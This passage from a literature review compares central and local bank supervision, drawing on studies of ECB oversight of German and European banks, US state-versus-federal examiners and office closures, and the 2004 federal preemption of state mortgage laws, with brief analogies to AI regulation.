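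Many German firms borrow from several banks, so researchers can compare how different banks assess the same firm. Suppose a toolmaker has one loan from a bank that moved to European Central Bank supervision and another from a bank that stayed under national supervision. If the toolmaker's business gets worse, both banks should raise their estimates of its risk. If only the bank that moved raises its estimate, the new supervisor is the more likely cause.

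After the handover, risk weights for the same firm rose by 7.1 percentage points at banks that moved to ECB supervision, relative to banks that stayed under national supervisors. The average weight had been about 47%, so a bank needed roughly 15% more capital to back the same loans. Estimated default probabilities rose by 4.1%. The difference in loan losses between the two groups did not change measurably, which suggests the loans had not become riskier.

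Size does not seem to explain the result. When Haselmann and colleagues kept only banks with less than €50 billion in assets, the rise was smaller, at 4.1 points, but still clear. When they kept only banks below €30 billion and drew a false dividing line at €15 billion, they found no difference between banks above and below it. The rise was 7.8 points when they left out the period between the announcement and the handover. The study's main weakness is its small number of banks. It has hundreds of thousands of loan observations, but a few unusual banks among the 14 that stayed could still distort the comparison.

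### Did German supervisors favour large banks?

Before 2014, German authorities supervised all 43 banks. The larger banks that would later move to ECB supervision reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though their loss rates on these loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared after the move, so the ECB's extra strictness roughly cancelled the discount that large banks had under German supervision.

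Haselmann and colleagues consider two reasons why a national supervisor might allow such a discount. Supervisors who hope for jobs at large banks, or give in to their lobbying, would favour large banks. Supervisors who worry about the local economy would favour troubled banks. Banks with high losses reported about the same weights as banks with low losses, so Haselmann and colleagues prefer the first explanation, which is a form of capture.

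Large banks' default estimates were only 2.2% lower than small banks', which is far too little to produce a gap of 8.2 points. Most of the gap must have come from other inputs, such as how much the bank expects to lose if a borrower does default. Large banks more often use the advanced version of the rules, which lets them estimate those inputs too. A more innocent possibility, then, is that German officials were willing to challenge these estimates but lacked the skill or time. The data cannot distinguish this from supervisors being captured by the banks.

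The finding of "equal treatment" compares large banks under the ECB with small banks under German authorities, so it shows only that the two supervisors ended up with similar standards. To see how the ECB treats its own banks, Haselmann and colleagues used balance sheets from across the euro area. They found no sign that it treated banks in six crisis-hit countries, including Italy and Greece, differently from the rest. The EU's auditors later accused the ECB of leniency towards the riskiest banks. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the auditors were looking at extra capital demands and deadlines for bad loans rather than risk models.

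### Does it matter who is on the team?

The ECB was short of staff at first, so the teams for its smaller banks consisted almost entirely of officials from the home country. If distance from home makes supervisors stricter, the effect should be larger at the big banks, where the ECB and other countries supplied more of the staff. Excluding the smaller banks did produce larger increases: risk weights rose by 8.4 points instead of 7.1, and default estimates by 8.3% instead of 4.1%.

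Big banks differ from small ones in more than who supervises them, so Haselmann and colleagues also compared banks of similar size that were all under the ECB. The supervisory team for a German bank with a subsidiary in France includes French officials. If the subsidiary is in the United States instead, the team includes no American officials, so Germans make up more of it. Risk weights rose by 2.2 points more at banks with the more international teams.

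The test is clever, but its result looks too strong. The share of domestic officials differed by only about 3% between the two kinds of bank. If the effect were proportional to staff numbers, replacing every German official would raise risk weights by more than 70 points, about ten times the main estimate. Perhaps a senior official from a second country has influence beyond one vote, or banks with business elsewhere in the euro area changed for some other reason. The paper's text and a note to its results table also define the comparison in opposite ways. The note is probably a mistake, but if it were correct, the finding would be reversed.

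### Did the ECB know less?

Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally than national supervisors did but had less information about them. Nobody can directly observe what a supervisor knows, so the researchers examined how well the banks' models distinguished good borrowers from bad ones. They assume that a well-informed supervisor will push a bank to make this distinction more accurately.

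The first measure ranks a bank's borrowers from riskiest to safest by the bank's own estimates, then checks how many of the borrowers that defaulted were ranked among the riskiest. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one.

| Banks | Score before the handover | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger banks that moved to the ECB | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Banks that stayed with German supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |

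The second measure is how widely a bank's default estimates vary, relative to their average. A knowledgeable supervisor would insist on very low estimates for good borrowers and very high ones for bad borrowers, where an ignorant supervisor might accept similar estimates for everyone. This spread fell by 6% at the larger ECB banks compared with the banks that stayed under national supervision.

The second measure is weak evidence because caution alone could produce the same result. Suppose a bank has two borrowers with default probabilities of 1% and 3%. The average is 2% and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 percentage point, so the ratio of standard deviation to average is 0.5. If the ECB tells the bank to add a safety margin of 0.15 points to every estimate, the average rises to 2.15% while the standard deviation stays at 1 point. The ratio drops by 7%, even though the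 bank can tell the two borrowers apart as well as before.

A flat margin would also shrink the ratio most among safe borrowers, whose default estimates are already low. The study found this pattern, as the relative spread fell by 9% among low default estimates and did not change reliably among high ones. Default estimates at these banks rose after the handover, so a supervisor's caution could explain most or all of the 6%.

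The ranking scores are better evidence, because adding the same margin to every estimate doesn't change the order of borrowers. But the ECB banks' score fell by only 0.02, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Most of the relative change came from improvement at the smaller banks, which still scored lower than the ECB banks at the end. Before 2014, the same German authorities supervised both groups, yet the ECB banks scored 0.63 and the smaller banks 0.52, so a lot of the score must depend on the bank rather than its supervisor.

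The mix of borrowers may also matter. The study finds that ECB banks cut lending to risky firms, and a bank with fewer obviously bad borrowers finds it harder to rank the rest, even if its model is just as good. The loss of information is therefore plausible, and Hayek's argument about local knowledge would predict it, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the ECB was stricter with large banks.

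### What happened to lending

A bank that needs more capital for each loan has a reason to lend less. Haselmann and colleagues found that lending to the same firm fell by about 10% at banks that moved to ECB supervision, relative to banks that stayed under national supervision, and by 14% at the larger banks that moved. Total lending in Germany did not shrink, because the banks that stayed were expanding.

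Some of the retreat began before the ECB was in charge. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes found that between 2011 and 2014, banks due to come under ECB supervision cut lending more than other banks did (summarised in Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026, *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*). They were shrinking their balance sheets to raise their capital ratios. The ECB supervised these banks for only the last two months of the period, so most of this was probably preparation for its arrival. The cut may be a one-off effect of changing supervisors, which would be weak evidence of how a central supervisor behaves once it is established.

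*Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019), the widest study of loans, gives a more favourable picture of the ECB, where three of the paper's four authors worked. It uses loan registers from 15 countries, with more than 280 million observations between 2012 and 2017. It measures risk by the share of a firm's debt on which payments are more than 90 days late.

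ECB supervision led banks to lend less to firms with late payments and more to firms without any. In Italy, Portugal and Spain, which the debt crisis had hit hard, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's late payments reduced its credit by about 8%. In less troubled countries, including Germany and France, the reduction was about 5%, but it disappeared when the economists compared loans to the same firm at the same time. Credit to firms with no late payments rose by 11% in the first group and by 6% to 15% in the second, though the 6% estimate was not statistically reliable. Banks did not cut lending to more productive industries, and they seem to have stopped propping up firms unlikely to recover.

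The timing supports the idea that the ECB caused this. In the crisis-hit countries, the change appeared in the second half of 2014, when the ECB took over, not when banks learned of the plan. Altavilla and colleagues also found no such change at banks in Romania and the Czech Republic that would have moved to ECB supervision if their countries had joined the system.

The increase in credit to sound firms is hard to reconcile with the German study, which found that ECB-supervised banks lent less to the same firm. Altavilla and colleagues count credit lines that firms have not yet drawn on, which may explain part of the difference. Germany may also differ from its neighbours, but confidentiality rules prevented Altavilla and colleagues from publishing results for individual countries.

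Baum and colleagues used annual accounts from 3,804 banks in 18 countries between 2010 and 2021. Loan growth at banks supervised by the ECB was 2.7 percentage points lower than otherwise expected, although this estimate was imprecise. The clearer result was that swings in loan growth were about 17% smaller under the ECB, measured by how far a bank's growth each year departed from its own average and from that of other banks in the country. A firm that relies on its bank may prefer slower but steadier lending to a boom followed by a sudden stop. When the researchers ran the same test on large banks that had stayed with national supervisors, they found no such difference, but they still describe their results as associations and do not claim that the ECB caused them.

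Two other studies point to lower risk. Avignone, Altunbas and colleagues (2021), in *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?*, compared 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and found that credit risk fell at banks supervised by the ECB relative to the others. This is consistent with banks dropping their worst borrowers, even if the loans they kept were no safer. Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) found that governments' credit ratings were better after the largest banks moved to ECB supervision. That was one purpose of the banking union, but the debt crisis was also ending, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

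### Why the ECB was stricter

Altavilla and colleagues agree with Haselmann and colleagues that national supervisors had not been especially soft on weak banks. A bank's stock of bad loans made no difference to how much it changed under the ECB. This counts against the idea that national supervisors spare troubled banks to protect the local economy.

The two studies differ on large banks. Altavilla and colleagues reason that if capture were the problem, the biggest change should come at the largest bank in each country, since it has the most influence over its national supervisor. They found no extra effect at those banks, but a much stronger effect at banks with more than €300 billion in assets, wherever they were based. They conclude that the ECB was stricter because it took account of the damage these banks could do across borders, which is the spillover argument for central supervision.

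In Germany, the largest banks have both the most influence at home and the most business abroad, so the German study could not have separated these explanations. The wider study can, but its evidence of capture is banks' lending to firms with late payments, which is only loosely connected to what supervisors decide, and neither study's result rules out the other's.

A third explanation is the ability of national supervisors. In the 2019 study, ECB supervision had a greater effect in countries with weaker public institutions, as measured by the World Bank. A newer version, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues' *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (2024), adds national supervisors' skills and resources as a cause, measured by postgraduate degrees, hours of training and the number of supervisors per bank. Baum and colleagues also found weak evidence that lending became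 steadier especially where national supervisors had received little training.

These explanations lead to different remedies. A country could fix a lack of ability by hiring and training better supervisors, without giving up control, but that would not fix spillovers.

### Where the risk went

Haselmann and colleagues think smaller banks under national supervisors picked up risky loans when the ECB made them more expensive for large banks. Smaller banks' share of lending to risky firms rose by around 6%. Compared with banks that stayed under national supervision, banks that moved to the ECB cut lending to the riskiest quarter of German firms by about 15% more than lending to other firms. The gap was larger for new loans. By the same comparison, the banks that moved also reduced their holdings of low-rated corporate bonds by about two-thirds relative to their safer bonds.

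If this is right, splitting supervision by size has a serious drawback, because risky business will move to the banks with the more lenient supervisor. The paper also describes a possible benefit. A government can close a small bank more easily than a giant one, so the same risks may do less damage if spread across many small banks, provided those banks can manage them.

Altavilla and colleagues found no evidence that smaller banks took over lending to firms with late payments. They added up each firm's credit from all its banks and found that the total for these firms fell when more of their loans came from ECB-supervised banks. It would have stayed roughly the same if smaller banks had made up the difference. Locally supervised banks seem to have cut back as well.

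The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Most of the German figures compare one group of banks with another, and a gap between the groups can open because one cuts its risky lending while the other does nothing. Smaller banks' share of risky loans would rise in that case too. The German study also found that smaller banks did not replace all of the lost lending. Firms that had borrowed only from banks that moved ended up with 8% to 10% less debt than firms that had borrowed only from banks that stayed. Their sales were 4% to 5% lower, and they had about 2% fewer employees.

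The studies also define risk differently. A firm in the riskiest quarter may be young or deep in debt but still paying its bills, and a regional bank might willingly lend to it. The same bank would probably turn away a firm three months behind on its payments. So fragile firms could have moved to smaller banks while failing firms lost credit everywhere.

The study by Baum and colleagues gives some evidence that business moved. Lending by locally supervised banks grew about one percentage point a year faster for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of the country's other banking assets supervised by the ECB. Baum and colleagues call this a positive spillover, since smaller banks may benefit from a more stable system. It could equally mean that smaller banks were taking customers the large banks no longer wanted. The study found no clear increase in bad loans at the smaller banks,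 but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

### Banks near the threshold

Two of the studies looked at banks close to the €30 billion line. Haselmann and colleagues found their effect among German banks below €50 billion as well as among the largest ones. Altavilla and colleagues compared the three smallest ECB-supervised banks in each country with the three largest that had stayed under national supervision. Although the two groups were similar in size, the ECB-supervised banks in crisis-hit countries again cut credit to firms with late payments. Banks therefore changed their behaviour when their supervisor changed, and size alone does not explain it.

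The evidence is less clear on whether banks stay small to avoid ECB supervision. Baum and colleagues warn that banks may try to get around supervision based on size, citing research by Alvero, Ando and Xiao on how banks avoid regulatory costs. The cuts in lending before 2014 are ambiguous, because a bank that shrinks to improve its capital ratio looks the same in the accounts as one that shrinks to stay below the size limit.

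If banks do limit their growth to keep their national supervisor, comparisons of banks near the size threshold become less reliable, because some of those below it would have chosen to stay there. These would probably be the banks that expected the ECB to be hardest on them. But staying small has limited benefit, since the ECB can take over supervision of any small bank that worries it.

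## American studies of bank examiners and field offices

When the European Central Bank took over supervision of large banks, decisions about them moved away from national authorities, and many of the people making those decisions now worked further from the banks. Either change could explain why a bank then behaved differently. In the United States, several agencies share supervision and their offices sometimes close or move, so economists have been able to study the two changes separately.

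### Two examiners for one bank

An American bank can get its licence from the federal government or from a state. A state-licensed bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A simple comparison of banks under different supervisors would prove little, because banks choose their licence, and a weak bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be more lenient.

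Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a 1994 law. To spare banks two examinations in the same year, the law led state and federal examiners to take turns, every 12 months at larger banks and every 18 at smaller ones. The schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, so if its loans start to go bad, which examiner arrives next is more or less luck. Each bank can therefore be compared with itself under the two examiners, almost as if a researcher had assigned them at random.

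Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5, and the score affects what it pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6. These figures are the source of the claim that federal examiners downgrade "almost twice" as often, which overstates the ratio. The ratio was about 2.7 for Federal Reserve examiners and 1.5 for FDIC examiners. The gap in scores was widest for management quality, the part of the score that depends most on judgement.

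State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as states undoing federal strictness. The upgrades are weaker evidence than the downgrades, because a bank that a federal examiner has marked down has a year or more to fix the problem, and a state examiner will be the next to see the improvement.

Banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits while a federal examiner's score was in force, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks prepare for the stricter federal examiners, the true gap in strictness is larger than the gap in scores. However, federal examiners may lower a bank's score early because they expect the next examiner to be lenient, which would make the gap look too large. The rotation covers only fairly healthy banks, since a bank must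 have scored 1 or 2 at its last examination to take part.

### Was the leniency harmful?

To test whether federal examiners were simply too harsh, Agarwal and colleagues looked at the states where the gap between state and federal scores was widest. More banks failed there, banks had repaid less of the money they received in the 2008 rescue, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove leniency caused the failures. A state in a deep slump might have both lenient examiners and failing banks.

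The study also followed individual banks over time. Where federal examiners had been unusually strict compared with state ones, the bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised the likelihood by 40%. This is better evidence, because the disagreement came before the trouble. But a problem bank is one that examiners score 4 or 5, so a harsh federal examiner could help to produce that outcome. The failures and the losses on asset sales do not have this weakness, although the study could link those only to states, not to particular disagreements.

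A separate test compared the rotation with the earlier system, in which both supervisors oversaw a bank in every period. After the switch, state-licensed banks received better scores than similar federally licensed ones, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. They also had lower costs, which was the purpose of the law. Having two supervisors was apparently stricter when both were always involved than when they took turns, because in a rotation the bank faces the tougher supervisor only half the time.

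### Why state examiners were softer

The gap between state and federal examiners depended most on the local economy. State examiners were most lenient in hard times, when banks most needed checking. The gap widened by around 50% when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and by around 20% when house-price growth fell by a similar amount.

Examiners' skill also mattered, since states that spent a larger share of their supervision budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks scores closer to those of federal examiners. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the assets under supervision made no clear difference.

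Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the "revolving door" hypothesis that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to be hired by them. They collected former state examiners' CVs from a networking website and counted how many had moved into finance. States where more examiners had done so were less lenient. Convictions of public officials for corruption did not predict leniency.

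The CV test has a flaw, because the same count also serves as the study's measure of examiners' quality. Banks presumably want to hire good examiners, and good examiners are stricter, so the effect of skill could hide some favour-seeking. State examiners were also about 30% more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay higher fees to the state, employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result fits almost any explanation. Capture remains possible, but concern for the local economy has much better evidence behind it. (In Germany, the loan data pointed the other way, towards favouritism for large banks.)

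State regulators can train their examiners better, but they cannot easily stop caring about local jobs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advised Europe, which was then designing its banking union, to set "tripwires" that would let a more distant supervisor step in, especially in hard times and at large banks.

### The office that lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly lent money for homes. The bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states, including Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, including the division's head. Only two of those who moved were field supervisors, and they had nearly 500 thrifts to watch across 550,000 square miles. Federal staff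 cuts slowed the hiring of replacements.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compared federally licensed thrifts in the Dallas district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules. Before the move, riskier property investments made up about 7.5% of assets in the district and 7.9% in the neighbouring Atlanta-run district. Afterwards, the share grew by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than in the rest of the country, and by the end of 1985 this difference had passed 7 points. Thrifts' own capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets in the mid-1980s, so even modest losses on these investments could ruin them.

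Texas and Louisiana had an oil boom and bust in these years, which might have produced the same pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district and, like Arkansas, did not depend much on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas still took on more risk. Commercial banks in the Dallas district had different supervisors and did not take on more risk.

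In early 1986, the head of the national thrift board persuaded ten other districts to lend the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of inspections. Many thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and the district's thrifts no longer added risk faster than thrifts elsewhere. The visiting examiners came from other regions and are unlikely to have known much about these thrifts, so having enough examiners with the power to act seems to have mattered more than familiarity. However, property values in the oil states were falling around the same time, which alone would have made speculative building less attractive.

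The delay was expensive. When thrifts in the district failed, the cost to the government, as a share of their assets, was 30 to 48 percentage points higher than for failed thrifts elsewhere. The district's failed thrifts were also about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed, which suggests that supervisors closed them too late. Kandrac and Schlusche also conclude that the loss of supervision caused more thrifts to fail, but they infer this from other districts, where thrifts that held more of the same risky investments failed more often.

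This is evidence about capacity rather than distance, since the office had moved to the largest metropolitan area in its district. Before the move, the district's president had warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". A government that merges local offices into a central one runs the same risk.

### When a field office closes

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, is better for studying the effects of distance between examiners and banks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), the OCC has headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices. When a field office closes, the banks it supervised keep the same supervisor and rules, but their examiners have further to travel.

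Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that banks that lost their nearby field office paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own funds and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, all of which raised their risk of failure. If closeness made examiners too friendly, the closures should have made banks safer. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that nearby staff learn things that a bank's reported figures capture poorly, and that moving from on-site to off-site supervision can make banks riskier.

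A later study, *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024), covers more agencies. It identifies 11 closures between 2004 and 2011, five each by the OCC and the FDIC and one by the Federal Reserve. All the banks in the study had less than $1 billion in assets. Three federal agencies divide up the banks in any one county, so a closure affects some banks while others nearby keep the same supervisor and office. Both groups face the same local economy. The closures also seem to have had little to do with the banks' condition, since agencies tended to shut offices next to a regional main office that was losing work.

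After a field office closed, the affected banks' loans rose by about 6% to 10% of their assets, with much of the increase in commercial property. A standard measure of how far a bank is from insolvency worsened by 19% to 32%. These changes began in the year of the closure. They were clear where the distance to the new office increased most and absent where it hardly increased, so the disruption of changing offices does not explain them.

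Lim and colleagues also looked at what distant examiners might be missing. The banks these examiners supervised set aside less money for expected loan losses, and did so later. The banks also paid higher dividends, and their profits fell relative to the risks they took. The fall in profits may mean that small banks had been getting useful advice from examiners nearby.

The new loans proved worse in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks whose office had closed before the crisis had 17% more bad loans during it than the average bank in the study, and were about five percentage points more likely to fail. The result on failures is fragile because only 11 of the 370 banks in this part of the study failed.

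The study assumes that the nearest office of the relevant agency supervised each bank, because the agencies do not publish which office supervises each bank. The results held among the banks where this assumption was most likely to be wrong. The two studies of closures also differ on capital. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks relied more on borrowed money after closures, whereas Lim and colleagues found no clear change in capital relative to the riskiness of assets.

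The distances are surprisingly small. Before the closures, the affected banks were on average about 96 kilometres from their office, and the study's averages imply that this rose by about a third. An extra half-hour's drive seems unlikely to have done so much harm by itself. Some banks probably also got new examiners who did not know them, and so lost the relationship they had with the old ones.

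The harm was greater when the OCC closed an office than when the FDIC or the Federal Reserve did. Lim and colleagues explain that national banks had only the OCC as their main supervisor, while the other banks still had a state supervisor. If that is right, state examiners were useful, though softer than federal ones, because they stayed when the federal examiners moved away.

### A lenient federal supervisor

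Central supervisors can be lenient. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency created after the thrift crisis of the 1980s, became known for it. A government inspector found that the agency had let two thrifts backdate capital injections to appear healthier than they were. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its licence to come under the agency's supervision, then had to merge with Bank of America to avoid failing. The agency also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency in 2011 and moved its 708 thrifts to the OCC and the FDIC.

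Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that the new supervisors were stricter. As a share of total loans, thrifts' reported bad loans rose by 0.37 percentage points compared with other banks, more than a quarter of the average level. Formal enforcement actions became more frequent and more detailed, and more directors and executives left.

The thrifts that the former agency had supervised then increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%, compared with other banks in the same county and year. The increase came from thrifts with plenty of capital, especially those that had changed their management or begun to model their risks formally. Thrifts with less capital cut such lending. Granja and Leuz found no sign that the new loans were riskier, and they think the stricter supervisors had pushed thrifts to become better lenders. Strict supervision therefore does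 not have to reduce lending, although it did in some of the European studies, but it helps if banks have enough capital to absorb the losses they must first admit.

The study shows how much one central agency can differ from another, but it is not direct evidence about which level of government should supervise, because both the old and the new supervisors were federal. The OCC took on 674 of the old agency's staff and trained them in its own methods. Thrifts faced stricter supervision even though many of the examiners were the same people, which suggests that an examiner's employer strongly influences how strict the examiner is.

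Local offices differed even within the OCC. The former agency's thrifts shifted their lending less towards small businesses where the OCC field office already supervised many banks that specialised in home loans, perhaps because its examiners were more comfortable with mortgages.

### An examiner's employer and an examiner's location

The rotation study and the field-office studies do not conflict, because "local" means different things in them. The rotation study seems to favour central supervision over supervision by local examiners, meaning those who answer to a state. The field-office studies seem to favour local supervision, meaning supervision by examiners who work near the bank, but every examiner in those studies answers to a federal agency.

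| Study | Whom examiners answered to | Where they worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Switched between state and federal | Not measured | Federal examiners were stricter |
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Federal throughout | Office moved, and most supervisors left | Thrifts took more risk |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Federal throughout | Further away | Banks took more risk |
| Lim and colleagues | Federal throughout | Further away | Banks took more risk, and more failed in the crisis |
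| Granja and Leuz | Switched between federal agencies | Not measured | New supervisors were stricter |

The results are compatible with having examiners answer to a central authority but work close to the firms. Federal bank supervisors already operate this way. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts and the FDIC into eight regions. No single district or region accounted for the strictness that Agarwal and colleagues found. For AI, the equivalent would be a federal agency with a permanent office in San Francisco.

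This is a stronger form of hub-and-spoke supervision than the European one, because the local examiners work for the central agency, while most of the ECB's teams work for national authorities.

However, no study has tested the combination directly. In the rotation study, federal and state agencies differ in training and money as well as in whom their examiners answer to. The office studies cover only federal examiners, so they cannot show whether a nearby state examiner does better or worse than a distant federal one. These studies therefore do not show which of the two a government should choose if it can afford only one.

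Working near a firm may also change an examiner's loyalties over time. A federal examiner who lives in a town where the bank is a big employer might come to worry about local jobs much as a state official does. The OCC has warned that examiners who stay with one bank for years can become too familiar with its managers, according to a 2013 report that Lim and colleagues quote. At small banks, the benefits of being close outweighed this danger on average, but a few offices could still have been badly captured.

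Economists could test much of this with existing data. The rotation study has examiners' scores from 1996 to 2010, and Lim and colleagues have mapped federal offices for many of the same years. Someone with access to both could check whether federal examiners who work near a bank are as strict as those further away, and whether they become more lenient when local unemployment rises, as state examiners do. If nearby federal examiners stay strict in a recession, and the banks they pass later have fewer losses, the case for central authority with a local presence would be much stronger. If they become more lenient, the central authority would have to rotate its staff between offices and lose some of the familiarity that made them useful.

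## What happened when federal law displaced state rules for national banks

In 2004 the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, declared that those banks no longer had to obey many state lending laws. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws in a similar way, and economists have measured what happened to the banks after the 2004 change.

State-licensed banks follow state law. National banks have a federal licence, or charter, and answer mainly to the OCC, though they still follow ordinary state law on matters such as contracts and property. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the two systems "co-exist and compete". They compete because a bank that dislikes one can move to the other. Many mortgages come from independent mortgage companies, which are not banks and have to follow state law.

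### The 2004 rule

In 1994 Congress restricted the most abusive high-cost mortgages, but its law covered only about 1% of subprime loans, which mostly go to people with poor credit. States went further, beginning with North Carolina in 1999. By 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws against "predatory lending", according to *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015). These laws commonly limited penalties for early repayment and required lenders to consider whether a borrower could repay.

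The OCC first exempted a single bank and its subsidiaries from Georgia's law in August 2003. The OCC's general rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), took effect in February 2004 and exempted all national banks and the lenders they owned from most state laws on mortgage terms. In a set of questions and answers, the OCC (2004) argued that inconsistent standards hurt banks' business and therefore their safety.

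The OCC replaced the state laws with a rule that banned unfair and deceptive practices, as well as loans based mainly on the home's foreclosure value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. OCC examiners continued to inspect the banks, but the rule had no limits on particular loan terms to match those in the stricter states. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) describes the remaining federal oversight, which relied on examinations, orders and non-binding guidelines, as weaker than the strong state laws and harder for outsiders to see.

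### Riskier loan terms

A prepayment penalty is a charge for paying off a loan early, usually by refinancing, and it can trap a borrower in an expensive mortgage. State laws consistently restricted these penalties, so they are a good test of what national banks did once state rules no longer applied to them.

Di Maggio and colleagues studied almost 7 million mortgages from 2002 to 2005 that lenders had sold to investors. In states with predatory-lending laws, they compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month. After the federal rule, national banks became about 14 percentage points more likely to include a prepayment penalty, relative to the other lenders. This was a large change, since about 30% of all loans in the sample had one. The penalties also applied for about four months longer, compared with an average of eight months.

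National banks might have changed for some other reason, such as interest rates that affected large and small lenders differently. The economists also looked at states without such laws, where the rule had nothing to displace. If the gap between national banks and other lenders grew by 20 points in states with the laws and by 5 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule would be 15 points.

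The effect on prepayment penalties was smaller in this stricter comparison, but still clear. The credit scores of national banks' customers fell by only about 10 points relative to other lenders' customers, compared with 41 points in the first comparison, so most of that larger drop probably had other causes. Loan size relative to home value still rose by 4%, compared with 6% in the first comparison, and cash-out refinancing rose by about 8% instead of 6%.

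The rule may also have affected lenders that still had to obey state law. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, interest-only loans, adjustable-rate loans and loans that postponed repayment of the debt each became about five or six percentage points more common among their competitors. State laws mostly did not restrict these features. The competitors did not increase their use of prepayment penalties, which the laws restricted. Their complex loans in these counties were also more likely to default.

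The evidence on competitors is less certain, because counties where national banks are strong differ from others in population and in how easily builders can add houses. Still, the result held when the economists matched similar counties. In the published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), they again found more prepayment penalties at national banks and riskier loans at their competitors, which used low introductory interest rates to attract borrowers.

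### Did more borrowers default?

Ding and colleagues compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which remained under state law. They followed 1.1 million risky mortgages from 2002 to 2006 and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing. Before the rule, national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans had 35% lower odds of default in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterwards, the odds were only 14% lower, a relative increase of about a third. Independent companies' loans in the states with strong laws also got worse, by about a tenth. After allowing for this trend, Ding and colleagues attribute a 20% increase in the odds of default to the rule.

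The earlier version found almost no effect for adjustable-rate refinancing, and on loans to buy a home, national banks did about as well as the market or slightly better. State laws were generally stricter on refinancing than on purchases, which could explain the difference between those two markets, but not why the effect hardly appeared in adjustable-rate refinancing. In the published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), however, the result is most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing. The two versions agree that the rule raised default risk in some of the refinancing market, but they give little reason to rely on the 20% figure.

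The study also left out loans that had ended before December 2006, including those that lenders had already foreclosed on. Its comparison with independent companies could understate the harm. If national banks pushed their competitors into riskier lending, as Di Maggio and colleagues believe, the rule would have affected the independent companies too, making them a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

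### Other causes of the mortgage crisis

The rule can explain only a small part of the crisis. Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that its direct effect on national banks accounts for about 10% of the increase in risky loan terms. Independent companies had to obey state law throughout, and their loans were more likely to default than national banks' loans in every category Ding and colleagues studied. Even in 2007, more than half of high-cost loans in states with strong laws came from lenders the federal exemptions did not cover.

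Many economists blame securitisation, the practice of selling loans to investors, because a lender that will not bear the losses has less reason to check borrowers. Others blame the models used to rate these investments as safe. The 2004 rule probably increased securitisation. Rating agencies worried about loans that might break state laws, and national banks became about 5% more likely to sell their mortgages after the rule freed them from those laws.

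The Heritage Foundation's *Prosperity Unleashed* (2017) blames the crisis on government policies that distorted the decisions of lenders and borrowers, rather than on deregulation. There is some evidence of such distortions. Di Maggio and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others on the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. The research found that banks lent about 5% more around the time of examinations under the act, and that these loans defaulted more often.

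These explanations may account for much more of the crisis than the 2004 rule does. But a nationwide cause cannot easily explain why national banks changed their loan terms more in states with laws against predatory lending than in states without them, so the rule seems to have made a dangerous market somewhat worse.

### What the state laws cost

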